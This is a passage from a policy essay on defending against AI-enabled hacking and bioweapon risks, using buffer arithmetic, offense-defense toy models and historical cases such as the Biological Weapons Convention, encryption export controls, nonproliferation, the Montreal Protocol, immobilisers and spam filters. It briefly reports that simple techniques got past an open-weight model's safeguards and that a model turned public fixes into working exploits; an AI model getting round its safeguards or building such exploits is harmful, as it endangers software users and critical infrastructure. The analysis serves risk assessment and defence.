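Suppose testers give clear warning two months before a company releases a model that can break into a common type of hospital equipment. An open-weight model matches it five months after the release, so the buffer is seven months. If the manufacturer needs two months to write a fix and hospitals need another three to install it, the margin is 7 − 5 = 2 months.

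Now suppose the same flaw affects a power station, where engineers can update the controls only during a yearly shutdown and the whole job takes 14 months. The margin is 7 − 14 = −7 months, so attackers can exploit the flaw for seven months before the power station is protected. Seven more months of restriction or an earlier shutdown would close the gap, so restriction and defence can partly replace each other. Hesitation also reduces the margin. If officials spend two months arguing about who will pay for the hospital fix, the hospitals have no margin left.

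Anthropic tried to use a buffer in this way in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish, and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

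Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and this account makes Anthropic's caution look good. But Epoch's hacking index supports the main point, since it puts GLM-5.3 only five points below Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months. In that time they found a great many flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, which is often the slowest step.

Toner says the approach could fail if the buffer is too short or the necessary changes are too hard to make. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would close the buffer with hardly any warning. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also excludes the danger that people lose control of a very capable AI system, because societies have long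 experience of new weapons in bad hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

### Why more investment can help attackers first

Even a defence that arrives early does little good if it protects only some of the targets. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) modelled how an attacker's chance of success changes as both sides invest more. In simple models of a ground invasion and of attacks on software, increases in investment by both sides favoured the attacker while investment was low and the defender once it was high. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

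In an invasion, for example, if each side has a handful of soldiers and the border is long, most of the border is unguarded. A few more soldiers on each side mainly help the invader, who can send them through a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to hold the entire line, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

A toy model shows how the same thing can happen with software. Suppose that a program contains many flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any particular flaw with probability p, independently of each other. Defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they found it and the defenders missed it, so the exposed share of flaws is

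p × (1 − p).

If both sides search badly and p is 0.1, the exposed share is 0.09. Better tools that raise p to 0.5 increase the exposed share to 0.25. At p = 0.99, it falls to about 0.01 because defenders have found almost everything that attackers could use. In this model, AI that helps everyone find flaws increases exposure until p reaches 0.5, then reduces it.

The favourable result depends on users installing the fixes. If they install only a fraction c of them, the exposed share becomes p × (1 − cp).

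| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | All fixes installed | 90% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

If users install only half of the fixes, exposure rises to about 0.5 and never falls, however good the tools become. At p = 0.99, even a 10% shortfall in installation makes the exposed share eleven times as large.

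In practice, the two sides rarely search equally well, and a head start helps. If defenders find 90% of flaws while attackers still find only 50%, and users install every fix, the exposed share is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a fifth of what it would be if both sides found half. The searches also overlap more than this calculation assumes, because teams with similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws. That overlap helps whoever looks first, and developers can do so by checking code before they release it. But programmers keep introducing flaws as they write new code, and an attacker may need only one. In a large system with 1,000 flaws, an exposed share of 1% leaves ten exposed.

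A defence is easiest to apply everywhere when few parties have to act. If a handful of companies make nearly all synthetic DNA, screening by those companies covers nearly every buyer, whereas a fix for office software has to reach every office that uses it.

Defenders pay to protect every target, whereas attackers pay for each attempt. If an attempt costs k and succeeds with probability s, each success costs the attacker k/s on average. A defence that cuts s from 10% to 1% makes each success ten times as expensive, but a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt cancels that gain.

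The price of using AI for hacking can fall sharply within months. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Criminals also have to move stolen money and avoid arrest, and there is no reason to expect these steps to become easier at the same rate. A defence that makes them harder, for example by freezing suspicious transfers, may therefore stay effective for longer than one that only makes the break-in harder.

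### How many failures can society bear?

The arithmetic that limits deterrence also limits defence. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts still have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. To bring that chance below 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

Whether stopping 99% of attacks is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack does. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment and carry on, but no one can reverse the deaths from a pandemic. Missile defence has the same difficulty, because a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city.

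The 63% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the defence has a hole all 100 attackers can use. The average number of successes is still one, but the chance of any success falls from 63% to 1%, and if the hole exists, all 100 get through. This is better if a single success would be a catastrophe, but worse if the main danger is too many failures at once, as when hundreds of hospitals lose their computers in the same week and nearby hospitals cannot take their patients. Widespread use of one defensive product can make attacks succeed or fail together in this way.

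In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, "easy nukes", he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon by sending an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody could have ruled out an easier method before physicists did the research.

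Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

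If nuclear weapons were easy to make, and even one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be thousands of people. No chokepoint would keep them from building one, and no defence could stop an explosion in a city centre. Bostrom concluded that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and that some other technologies that could devastate civilisation would require stronger global governance.

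Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised the school of thought Bostrom belongs to for recommending dangerous remedies. Exceptional powers that a government takes to prevent a catastrophe can cause one. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could entrench a tyranny, but thinks it might still be the lesser evil in a sufficiently vulnerable world. Toner's account of fixed capabilities adds a practical objection, because monitoring has to become more invasive, and works less well, as the necessary equipment shrinks.

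Supporters of d/acc can object to the image of the urn because the damage an invention does depends on the defences people have when it arrives, so no ball is black in every world. A new virus would be far more dangerous in a society without vaccines or clean indoor air than in one with both. Bostrom has favoured protective technologies since 2002, so the disagreement is about whether they will be enough. Thought experiments can't settle that, since easy nukes show only that a black ball is conceivable, not how likely one is. The long run of white and grey balls is not very reassuring either, because nobody would be left to record a black one.

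The vulnerable world hypothesis is more useful for assessing particular harms than for forecasting. Ransomware is not a black ball, because its victims usually recover. An engineered pandemic comes much closer, but whether it qualifies depends on how many people could cause one and how quickly others could contain it.

### When defensive AI helps attackers

Attackers can also use some defences. In the toy model, a public flaw-finding tool that raises p from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts exposure from 0.25 to 0.01 for users who install every fix, but raises it from 0.38 to 0.50 for users who install only half.

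Fixes also give attackers information. Open-source developers often publish a repair before the finished update reaches users, and anyone can study the repair to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with repairs to the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 turned the published repairs into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. As defenders use AI to repair more flaws, they also publish more information that attackers can use. To benefit more than attackers do, defenders have to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users.

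Open-weight models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Cisco has released open models that search for flaws in code, and attackers can use them on other people's code. After Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied that this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

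Each view applies in some cases, depending on how the defence spreads. When a browser maker adds a malicious site to its blocklist, every user is protected within hours without doing anything. But if each hospital has to test and install its own update, attackers will usually be faster.

Other defences, such as stockpiled masks and backup generators, offer attackers little or nothing. A spam filter is in between, because a fraudster with a copy of it can keep rewording a message until it passes. When a tool is useful to both sides, defenders can gain by having it first, which was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing.

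### Conditions for judging a harm

Few AI harms are ideal for defence in every respect. A short buffer or patchy coverage matters less where people can recover from a successful attack, and matters enormously where they cannot. Defence can carry more of the burden the more of these questions have the answer yes:

1. Will defenders get clear warning, and can they deploy the protection before the dangerous ability is widely available?
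2. Can the protection reach nearly every target, including the poorest and most careless, or is there a chokepoint that spares them the work?
3. Is it cheaper for defenders to stop additional attempts than for attackers to make them?
4. Can society absorb the attacks that still get through, even if many succeed at once?
5. Do defenders gain more than attackers from the tools and information that the defence makes available?

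## When have rules held against people determined to break them?

Governments have tried to keep several dangerous technologies from people who wanted them, with very different results. Four examples are the rules on biological weapons, encryption software, nuclear weapons and gases that damage the ozone layer. In each case, some people meant to get around the rule. How well it held depended on what it banned, whether cheats needed anything scarce, and whether anyone could catch them. The rules also differed in the burdens they placed on people who obeyed them.

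### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but lets countries keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes. Legality therefore depends on intent. A laboratory that works on an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax, just as a weapons laboratory does. The Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

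The United States had ended its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Convention but secretly expanded its programme for decades, according to Infection Control Today. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American agencies blamed a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive show that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted the American account, which rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. In 1988 two Soviet physicians toured the United States presenting a detailed version of the meat explanation, and Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible, though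 they wanted more evidence.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could not look for evidence in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. The researchers mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Sixty were in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday 2 April and rarely did so again that month. Five of the patients were reservists whose classes at a neighbouring army base had begun that morning.

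The team concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory that day. The release killed at least 66 people, though it probably weighed less than a gram and may have weighed only a few milligrams.

This settled where the anthrax came from, but not what the laboratory was doing with it. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine and knew of no leak. President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, said in 1992 that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. The head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee then cast doubt on that account. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. He said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city. That is hard to reconcile with the study, which found that only 1 to 2% of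 workers at a factory in the path of the spores fell ill. At that rate, the whole city would have had 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

Secrecy probably led to deaths as well. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were facing, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. By the time doctors confirmed anthrax for themselves on 11 April, at least 14 people had died.

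The Convention did very little to stop a state that was determined to cheat. An accident raised suspicions about the Soviet programme, but independent scientists could not establish the basic facts until 13 years later, after a change of government. Even when they published, American scientists suspected that the laboratory was still operating, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Most other members seem never to have built biological weapons, but many had no wish to, so it is unclear how much credit the Convention deserves. Countries that honoured it gave up a weapon that a rival went on developing. Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

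### American export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For decades after the Second World War, American law classed encryption products as munitions, and a company needed a licence for each foreign customer, though people in the United States could use any encryption they liked. The purpose was to keep strong encryption away from the targets of American eavesdropping.

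*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) judges that American export controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. The controls worked through the American computer industry, which made more than half of the world's information technology sales. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), agreed with supporters that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because few foreign companies sold ordinary software with encryption built in.

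But the report also noted that major powers wrote their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable. Few people encrypted anything in the United States either, where no rule stopped them, so much of the controls' apparent success abroad may have been due to indifference. The controls worked best on people who weren't trying very hard to keep secrets, and the governments that American spies most wanted to overhear were the least affected.

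In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Three years later Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 computer.

Stronger software was already spreading. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written an email program called PGP with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could read easily, and the government did not try to stop it. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found that buyers could by then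 choose from 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, though a group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the survey. Three years earlier, the National Research Council had found some very poor foreign products, including a British program that accepted a one-character key.

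The government gave way on encryption exports in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it kept the right to review products before export and to license sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Diffie and Landau think the internet did most to defeat the policy, because online commerce needed encryption and people could send software across borders with a click. They also point to open-source programmers abroad, who could add encryption to American code, and to a lawsuit that might have ended with the Supreme Court treating code as protected speech. European governments had become keener on encryption after learning of an American-led eavesdropping network. Even the Pentagon had a reason to give in, because it wanted to save money by buying secure commercial software.

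The controls hurt companies that obeyed them, and their customers. Few companies wanted to make and support two versions of a product, so they often sold the weak one to everybody. Americans could buy a boxed copy of the Netscape browser with strong encryption, but most downloaded the free version, whose encryption was weak enough for export. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* cited an estimate that American companies could lose as much as $60 billion in sales by the end of the decade. Such figures are shaky, because the National Research Council found that plausible estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to the value of every product that might include encryption.

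The weak encryption remained in use fifteen years after the rule ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a method of encryption, and in 2015 many web servers still accepted the "export-grade" methods of the 1990s. In March of that year researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled the connection could exploit bugs in common browsers to force them to use a weak key, and then crack the key. One group spent about $100 to crack the export-grade key of a website belonging to the National Security Agency, America's own eavesdropping service, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The attack suited spies better than ordinary criminals because the attacker had to get between the user and the website.

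Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted were at risk on the day of the announcement. A week later the figure was 6.5%, so operators could remove the old methods quickly once they had a reason to.

A few months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) described Logjam, a related attack that exploited a flaw in the design of the connection itself. Among the million most popular websites, it worked against 8.4% of those that offered secure connections. Many servers shared the same large prime number, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations for that prime and then break each connection in about a minute. The 1990s keys were meant to be breakable only by the National Security Agency, but two decades of faster computers had put them within reach of university researchers.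 In a 2016 talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian stressed that the old rules had ended up harming people whose own software used modern encryption.

### Nuclear nonproliferation

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to work towards disarmament, and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Kennedy's fear is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, but many countries with the money and the engineers to build a bomb have chosen not to.

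A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can make only in large, specialised plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that declared nuclear material does not go missing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because uranium is so hard to do without. They also stress how much effort this took, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

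Alliances helped inspectors. Japan, West Germany and South Korea had American protection, so they had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. When South Korea and Taiwan secretly worked towards them in the 1970s, the United States pressed both to stop, and they depended on it too much to refuse. Governments sometimes used force against enemies. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

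The treaty has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three built nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq joined, then ran a secret weapons programme whose scale inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Controls on enrichment technology also failed when the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After the discovery in Iraq, the agency drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but these rules apply only to countries that accept them.

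Historians dispute how much of the restraint came from the treaty. Alliances, the expense of a weapons programme and lack of interest explain some of it. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as the threats around it faded. Historians also disagree about whether the 1981 raid set Iraq back or drove it to start a larger programme in secret. Mistakes in enforcement can be terrible, too. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

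### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Members later tightened the agreement to ban production worldwide by 2010.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was fairly easy because chemical companies could sell other gases for the same uses. Richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones convert their factories, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

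The Protocol also had an unusually good way to catch cheats. CFCs stay in the air for decades and mix around the globe, so scientists can estimate total emissions from a few remote stations without asking any government for access. From 2002 to 2012, two independent networks of stations recorded a steady fall in the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam. After that, the fall slowed by about half.

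Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over time (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. They concluded that someone was probably making the gas illegally, but warned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

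Stations on islands off South Korea and Japan pick up air from the Asian mainland. Using their data, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and nobody has identified the source of the rest.

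China inspected factories and announced tougher enforcement. Its inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the measurements implied, but CFC-11 emissions soon fell. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) put the drop at about 18,000 tonnes in one year, which brought emissions back to the level of 2008 to 2012, and gave enforcement in China and elsewhere as the likely reason. The drop happened before the COVID-19 lockdowns, so the pandemic could not explain it.

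How much damage the cheats did is in dispute. EFCTC, a trade body for European makers of similar gases, said in response to the 2018 findings that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued. The 2021 study raised more concern about illegal production that continued for decades. It also estimated that cheats had left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products, from which it will leak for years. The wide range shows how little is known about what the factories made. The monitoring worked, but slowly. Emissions started to climb around 2013, and the first public evidence came in 2018.

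### What separated the rules that held

The Montreal Protocol held best, and nuclear nonproliferation held well enough to keep the number of nuclear powers small. In both cases, cheats needed large factories, outsiders had some way to detect them, and most countries had a tolerable alternative, either another gas or a powerful ally. Encryption software needed no factory, and once online commerce grew, weak encryption was no longer a tolerable alternative. Biological weapons needed laboratories, but these looked like legal ones from the outside, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect them.

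The cheats also differed in how determined they were and in who was supposed to stop them. People making illegal CFC-11 presumably wanted to save money, and their government was willing to shut them down. The Soviet Union wanted weapons, and its own police helped hide them. North Korea put up with isolation and sanctions to get a bomb. None of the four rules reliably stopped a determined state by legal means alone, but the nuclear rules made the attempt slow and costly, which gave other countries time to react.

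Similar questions apply to AI, but the answers depend on which activity a rule tries to control.

| Rule | What a cheat needs | How outsiders can detect it | Alternative for those who obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | A laboratory much like a legal one | Accidents, defectors and spies | Peaceful research |
| Encryption export controls | A copy of the software, or a good programmer | Hardly at all | Weak encryption |
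| Nuclear nonproliferation | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Inspections, satellites and spies | Nuclear energy; an ally's protection |
| Montreal Protocol | A chemical factory | Air samples from anywhere in the world | Other gases |
| A limit on training powerful AI models | Thousands of advanced chips | Chip sales, power use and inspections | Models without the banned ability |
| A ban on using a published model | A download and a few chips | Hardly at all | Hosted models with safeguards |

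### How far AI resembles each case

Published models have most in common with encryption, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. Anyone can copy them, several countries make them, and ordinary businesses want them. The resemblance is weaker before a model is published. Protesters in the 1990s wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm, and a competent programmer could rebuild the algorithm from that code. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model that way, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing. So a government has a chance to stop the first copy of a model from getting out, which it never really had with encryption.

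The good outcome of encryption's spread is also a weak argument for letting AI spread. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. It could do so because it is itself a defence, so its spread protected far more people than it endangered. An AI model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have no comparable benefit to offset the danger. The history shows that rules tend not to stop easily copied software from spreading, but we can't infer from it how much harm will follow when they fail.

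The side effects look more likely to recur. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models was aimed at foreigners but also shut out Americans, much as the encryption controls weakened American browsers. FREAK and Logjam show the risk of any rule that makes companies build a weakness into their products, such as hidden access for the authorities. Engineers may leave the weakness in place long after the law has changed, and attackers will have better tools by then.

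Training is closer to the nuclear case, although Toner objects to the comparison with uranium because a given ability needs fewer chips every year. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments built the nuclear system once and could then rely on it for decades, whereas they would have to keep extending an AI version as new digital technologies appeared. This is a strong objection to permanent control but a weaker one to a temporary delay.

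Monitoring stations on remote islands can detect factory emissions that the owners don't report, but nothing comparable exists for detecting a forbidden training run or a private copy of a downloaded model. After the Chinese emissions came to light, the atmospheric scientist Ravi Ravishankara spoke of "the need for verification and continued vigilance" in Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019). For AI, verification would have to come from inspectors in data centres, records of chip sales and whistleblowers, all of which a hostile government can obstruct.

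The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent where good substitutes exist. A refrigerator cools equally well with a different gas, and a model without expert knowledge of how to make viruses more contagious would serve most people almost as well as one with it. The few researchers who need that knowledge could get vetted access. Hacking ability has no such substitute, because millions of defenders need it too. A narrow limit on biological knowledge should therefore be easier to sustain than a limit on hacking ability.

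An AI treaty that relied on promises would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. A banned experiment could run on the same chips as permitted work, and the staff could call it safety testing, much as the officials in Sverdlovsk said they were working on a vaccine. Inspectors would need access to the work to tell the difference, and companies and armies would resist for the same reasons that the inspection plan failed in 2001.

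## When have technical defences worked, and when have they failed?

Technical defences have as mixed a record as rules. Engine immobilisers, spam filters, software fixes, reinforced cockpit doors and missile interceptors don't depend on attackers obeying them, but they have to withstand attackers' efforts to get round them. Immobilisers held off most car thieves for about a decade. The fix that would have stopped the 2017 WannaCry attack came out two months beforehand, but many computers still didn't have it when the attack began.

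### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser keeps a car's engine from starting unless it detects the right key. Before immobilisers, thieves could start many cars by hot-wiring them. Car theft in Europe rose sharply in the early 1990s, partly because the fall of the Iron Curtain opened new markets for stolen cars. In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive requiring immobilisers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

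The mandate created a natural experiment, which van Ours and Vollaard (2013) analysed in *The Engine Immobilizer*. Under the directive, a car got an immobiliser because of the year it was built, whatever its risk of theft. This matters because people who choose to buy a security device often have more reason to fear theft, which can distort a simple comparison of protected and unprotected cars. Using Dutch records from 1995 to 2008, they calculated yearly theft rates for 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5 series. They compared cars built before and after the device became standard in each model, adjusting for the car's age, its build year and the general level of theft in each calendar year.

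An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* reported that cars with an immobiliser had a 72% lower theft rate, but that thieves had partly moved to older cars without one, whose theft rate rose by 26%, leaving a net reduction of 46%. Both reductions are too high because they are coefficients from a logarithmic model, not percentages. A coefficient of −0.72 multiplies the theft rate by e^−0.72, or 0.49, which is a fall of 51%. The same conversion gives a net reduction of 37%. The published version (2016) gives 40% after allowing for the shift to older cars.

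Preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total. A car theft costs society an estimated €5,000 to €12,000, so the mandate saved much more than it cost.

Some thieves adapted by stealing keys from homes and changing rooms, or by hauling cars away on trucks. Van Ours and Vollaard report that thieves took about ten years to learn to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. This required preparation and technical knowledge that most joyriders lacked. The device also protected cheap cars far better than expensive ones, probably because professionals have little interest in cheap ones. For executive models, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A defence that mainly stops amateurs is vulnerable to anything that gives them a professional's knowledge, and one of the main worries about AI is that it could do this.

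The United States had no such mandate, but most carmakers fitted immobilisers. By 2015 they were standard on 96% of other makers' model ranges but only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). Even so, before 2020 owners of the two brands made theft claims at about the national average rate.

Then videos on social media showed how to start these cars without a key. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias in Minneapolis and Saint Paul rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025), which linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis to five homicides and 265 road accidents. Nationally, the rate of theft claims for the two brands was more than 11 times as high in late 2023 as in early 2020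 (Autobody News, *Software upgrade cuts Hyundai Kia theft rates*). The cars had been just as easy to steal for a decade, but teenagers could now learn the method in a few minutes.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software update that stops the engine from starting without a key, provided the driver has locked the car with the fob. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start. By the end of 2024, only 41% of the eligible Hyundais had the update.

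Thirty-five attorneys general alleged that thieves often bypassed the update. In a December 2025 settlement, the companies agreed to put immobilisers in every car they sell in the United States and to offer free metal shields for the ignitions of older cars. They estimate that the shields could cost more than $500 million.

### Spam filters and the spammers' banks

People fought spam with a rule and a technical defence at the same time. The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, allows unsolicited advertising by email but requires honest sender details, a postal address and a way to opt out.

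Two years later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, reported on it to Congress. *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) found that legitimate marketers had complied in large numbers and that less spam was reaching inboxes. The FTC credited better filters for the drop in spam reaching inboxes, but more of the remaining spam carried malicious software. In announcing the report, the FTC also claimed that law enforcement had deterred spammers.

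Other evidence for deterrence is thin. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* cites figures from MX Logic, a spam-filter vendor, showing that at most 7% of spam ever complied with the law, and less than 1% throughout its third year. MX Logic had an interest in reporting low compliance, but *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found that the law had no observable effect on the amount of spam.

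*Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) complicates this with a larger analysis of 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013. The volume of spam did not visibly change when the law took effect, but it tended to be lower in months that followed more trials and convictions. Longer detentions were also associated with less spam, but fines were not, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. These are only correlations, based on cases that made the news, but they suggest that the law might have done more if the authorities had enforced it more often.

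A spam filter works whether or not the sender obeys the law. It checks where a message comes from, what it contains and which sites it links to, and blocks the message if it seems likely enough to be spam. Email providers installed filters without being legally required to, because customers hated spam and could leave. Few providers had to act, because nine companies ran more than 60% of American consumer email accounts in 2005.

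Spammers adapted by sending mail from networks of hijacked home computers and by linking to web addresses that they soon abandoned. *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, a report that the computer scientist Matt Bishop wrote for the FTC, warned that technology has limited power against senders who try to evade it. Spammers could also send more mail. In 2008, researchers who had infiltrated one network of hijacked computers counted 28 sales from about 350 million messages. When sending a message costs almost nothing, a spammer can offset a filter that halves sales by sending twice as many messages.

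Some of the same researchers then looked for a part of the business that would be harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied sellers of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, collecting nearly a billion links from three months of spam and making more than 100 purchases. One advertisement for Viagra led them to a web address registered in Russia, a shop hosted in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

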